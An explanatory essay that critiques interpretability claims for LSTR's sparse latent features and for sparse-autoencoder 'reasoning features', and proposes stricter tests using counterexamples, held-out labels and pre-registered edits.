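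This shows that the feature can influence the answer, but it is very weak evidence that the feature represents multiplication. Suppose that amplifying a real multiplication feature gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, and that an equally large push in an arbitrary direction does so 80% of the time. Then a wrong answer favours the multiplication label by a factor of only 90/80, or about 1.1. Confirming a more specific prediction would be much stronger evidence. If the problem calls for 10 + 5 and the label is right, amplifying the feature should change the answer from 15 to 50. If that happened 60% of the time with a real multiplication feature and 1% of the time with an arbitrary push, an answer of 50 would favour the label by a factor of 60.

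A multiplication feature was highly active in apparently the same problem, which is also a little odd because the visible labels include a division sign. The solution may use both operations, or the label may be wrong.

### What changed between the two versions

In the first version of their paper, from 2 February 2026, Wang and colleagues said that LSTR is substantially more interpretable than dense methods. They described its features as interpretable and causally effective, and took the multiplication edit as proof of this.

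A revised version, published by the end of August, makes more modest claims. Wang and colleagues now say that LSTR gives people a small set of features to inspect and alter, and that what the features mean is an "open empirical question". They call the token labels a weak probe and leave systematic labeling to future work. Their causal claim now relies on the ablations of several features at once. In the title, they changed "active operators" to "causally testable operators".

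The revised claims fit the evidence much better, but some of the old ones remain. The related work section still describes LSTR as building its transitions from interpretable features, and an appendix still presents uneven feature use as a sign of specialization.

### Why uneven use doesn't imply a single meaning

The appendix relies on the Gini coefficient. If $u_i$ is the number of steps at which feature $i$ is active, and there are $n$ features, the coefficient is:

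$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |u_i - u_j|}{2n\sum_i u_i}$$

It is 0.93 for the full model and 0.71 for the version trained without the skip path. Wang and colleagues think the skip path absorbs background information, which lets a small set of features specialize.

The formula contains only counts, so it can't distinguish a feature with one meaning from a feature with several. Suppose a feature is active at 50 of 1,000 steps. It might be active whenever the next number is 10, or for the number 10, the word "left" and closing brackets. Its count is 50 either way, so $G$ is the same.

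More concentrated use could, if anything, make a feature less likely to have a single meaning. If a share $p$ of the features were used equally and the rest were never used, $G$ would be $1 - p$. A coefficient of 0.93 would then correspond to about 2,300 of the 32,768 features, each active at about one step in 18, and 0.71 to about 9,500 features, each active at about one step in 74. The real distribution is more skewed, so the most used features are active much more often than this. A feature active at a large share of all steps can't stand for anything very specific, though it could still have a clear but uninteresting meaning, such as "an equals sign comes next".

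Some evidence suggests that a dense path can improve the sparse features beside it. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* adds a linear path next to a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter Google model. The path can carry only 24 independent numbers. It cut the number of features that are active almost all the time by up to 84%, and the remaining features did better in tests that use a few of them to detect or alter a concept. The model's predictions became worse without the dense path.

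LSTR differs from that experiment in that its skip path has no such limit on its rank, so it can carry reasoning as well as background. The Gemma study also tested feature quality directly instead of inferring it from how often features were active. If LSTR's skip path had taken over the work of always-active features, we might expect use of the remaining features to become more even, but it became more concentrated.

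Wang and colleagues also measured how long features stay active. In correct solutions, more features persisted from one step to the next, while incorrect solutions began with a larger and less stable set. This difference could help detect errors even if nobody knew what the features meant. But the persistence of features makes the token labels harder to accept. With blocks of two tokens, each latent state stands for a different part of the written solution, so a feature that stays active through several steps can't simply represent "10" or "/". It might represent the topic of the problem or how far the solution has progressed, neither of which the closest token would reveal.

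### Sparse features in ordinary reasoning models

Researchers have done more to test what sparse features mean in models that write out their reasoning. Those features come from sparse autoencoders, which take no part in the models' reasoning.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, argue that some sparse features correspond to reasoning. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 often use words that people use when thinking something through, and the researchers used a metric called ReasonScore to find the features active at those moments. Some of these features matched uncertainty, exploratory thinking or reflection. Amplifying them improved performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. A comparison of models suggested that the features exist only in models capable of reasoning.

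The gain in performance doesn't show what the features represent. A feature that only makes the model write "wait" more often would also lengthen its reasoning, and longer reasoning often produces more correct answers. The comparison between models has the same problem, since a model that rarely writes "wait" has little use for a feature that detects or produces it. *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a small set of features causally associated with reasoning in several families of models. Its interventions are evidence that these features influence reasoning, but a feature can do that whatever it represents.

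*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* comes closer to LSTR's approach. It describes a whole reasoning step with a few features, given the preceding context, so the features should capture only what the step adds. Linear classifiers could use these features to predict a step's length, how it would begin, and whether it was correct and logical. The activations evidently contain information about the quality of a step, but a classifier can combine many features, so no single feature has to mean "this step is correct". The classifier might also rely on the step's length or wording, if these differ between good and bad reasoning.

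### Testing features with counterexamples

The strongest challenge comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Many researchers look for reasoning features by comparing activations on reasoning text with activations on other text. Ma and colleagues did the same, then looked for evidence that the resulting features do not track reasoning. They count a feature as a reasoning feature only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, does not activate on phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

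To find candidates, they took maths solutions and general questions with written reasoning, and compared them with ordinary web text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every 64-token passage and ranked the features by Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on other text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The top 100 features in each setting became candidates. This ranking can place a feature that detects the word "wait" as high as one that detects a model revising its reasoning.

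The first test separates these two possibilities by adding words to the web text. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most, then inserted a few of them into passages that contained no reasoning. If activation rose sharply, the words alone were enough to activate the feature. The table shows the results for their three main models, as ranges over layers and datasets. Ma and colleagues count $d$ of at least 0.5 as a medium or large effect and $d$ between 0.2 and 0.5 as a small one.

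| Model | Medium or large effect | Small effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 29–64% | 15–25% | 17–55% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 54–75% | 14–19% | 10–28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 39–58% | 19–20% | 23–41% |

Across all 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues report that inserted words activated 45% to 90% of the candidate features. These figures include small effects, and each feature's result comes from the insertion method that worked best for it. Luck may therefore explain some of the small effects, but it is less likely to explain the medium and large ones.

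The second test looked at features that the words alone hardly affected. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received examples that activated a feature and proposed what the feature might detect. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and rewrote the original reasoning so that the feature should stay inactive. The text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the activation passed half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning. A rewrite counted if the activation stayed below one twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

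None of the 248 features tested were classified as genuine reasoning features, and 236 were classified with high confidence as detecting something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given". These features also activated on unrelated text written in that style, but not on reasoning that avoided it.

This standard is demanding, since a feature that tracked backtracking fairly well but missed some unusual phrasings would fail. The procedure also relied on Gemini to propose the explanations, write the counterexamples and make the final judgment. It would help to know how features with an undisputed meaning, such as "this text is in French", do under the same procedure. If they also failed, zero out of 248 would be much less surprising.

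The results also don't directly refute Galichin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues used that team's autoencoder for the DeepSeek model but selected features by comparing texts instead of using ReasonScore. Still, ReasonScore starts from a list of words, so the features it selects need this kind of test at least as much.

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the features in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. On AIME, a maths competition, accuracy went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it went from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe these changes as minimal or negative, but some are large. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the edit probably stopped the model from giving valid answers. A drop in accuracy after amplification therefore isn't enough to show that a feature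 represents reasoning. For the same reason, the wrong answer in LSTR's multiplication example isn't enough to confirm that feature's label.

### Why sparsity favours simple cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of how a sparse method could pick out a cue and miss the reasoning. They model an activation on reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

$$h = a v + b g$$

The direction $v$ is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between different ways of expressing the same kind of reasoning. It spreads randomly over $m$ other directions, and $b$ sets its overall size. Even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, a rule that keeps only the $K$ largest activations recovers a limited share of the second part:

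$$\frac{\text{expected energy recovered}}{b^2} \le \frac{K}{m}\big(2\ln(2m) + 2\big)$$

"Energy" here means squared length. The cue is easy to keep because all of its energy lies in one direction. The other part may have just as much energy in total, but it is spread over many directions, with very little in each.

If a cue has size 1 in one of LSTR's dimensions, and a varied part also has size 1 but spreads over the remaining 2,047, each of those has a typical size of about 0.02. The cue will almost certainly be the largest activation. With $K = 128$ the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it rules nothing out. A direct calculation with the same model suggests that the 128 largest activations would include the cue and about a third of the varied part. The five largest would include the cue and only about 2% of the varied part. The bias is therefore much stronger for a person who inspects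 only those five than in what LSTR passes on.

The model is greatly simplified. It assumes orthogonal directions, whereas LSTR's much larger dictionary could devote single features to common combinations. Real reasoning also has more structure than random variation. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, and they acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features that make sense only together.

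LSTR's training targets are built from word embeddings, so they favour features that stand for individual words. This may bias the features more than sparsity does. The bias isn't necessarily a problem in arithmetic, where an inspector would want a feature that reliably stood for "30". It would be a bigger problem for reasoning that people can phrase in many ways, because a feature close to "because" might accompany any explanation, good or bad.

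### How to test LSTR's labels

LSTR needs a test in which researchers write feature labels using one set of problems, then use those labels to predict what the features do on problems they haven't looked at.

Suppose researchers label a feature "multiplication" and test it on 1,000 new latent steps, 200 of which lead into a multiplication. If the feature were active at 180 of those 200 steps and at 40 of the other 800, that would be a good result. A feature that was active at 90% of all steps would also be active at 180 of the 200, but it would be active at 720 of the other 800. Because LSTR uses its features so unevenly, researchers would have to report how often the feature is active at both kinds of step.

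Counterexamples would make the test harder to pass by accident. The question about Carmen's crosswords requires 10 × 3 but doesn't contain the words "times" or "multiply". Another question could contain "times" without requiring multiplication, for example if Carmen went to the shop three times and bought 10 pencils altogether. A label based on meaning should be correct for both questions.

Predicting activations would still leave open what the feature contributes. It might add a multiplication sign to the next state without having any effect on the calculation. The researchers would therefore edit the features and write down the expected answers beforehand:

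```
problem needs 10 + 5;  unedited answer 15
weaken the "+" feature and strengthen the "×" feature;  predicted answer 50
change two unrelated features by the same amounts;  predicted answer 15
```

They would count how often the model gave exactly the predicted answer and compare this with the rate when they assign the labels to features at random.

The skip path complicates both parts of the test. A true multiplication feature might stay inactive when the skip path already provides the multiplication sign, and its label would then seem wrong on those problems. The skip path could also pass on the original operation after an edit and cancel the edit's effect. The version trained without a skip path would avoid both difficulties.

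Nobody could check all 32,768 features by hand, but a random sample of about a hundred, weighted by how often each is active, would show what share of the model's activity the labels can predict. The sample has to be random because, with so many features, someone could always find a few whose closest tokens seem to form a meaningful pattern.
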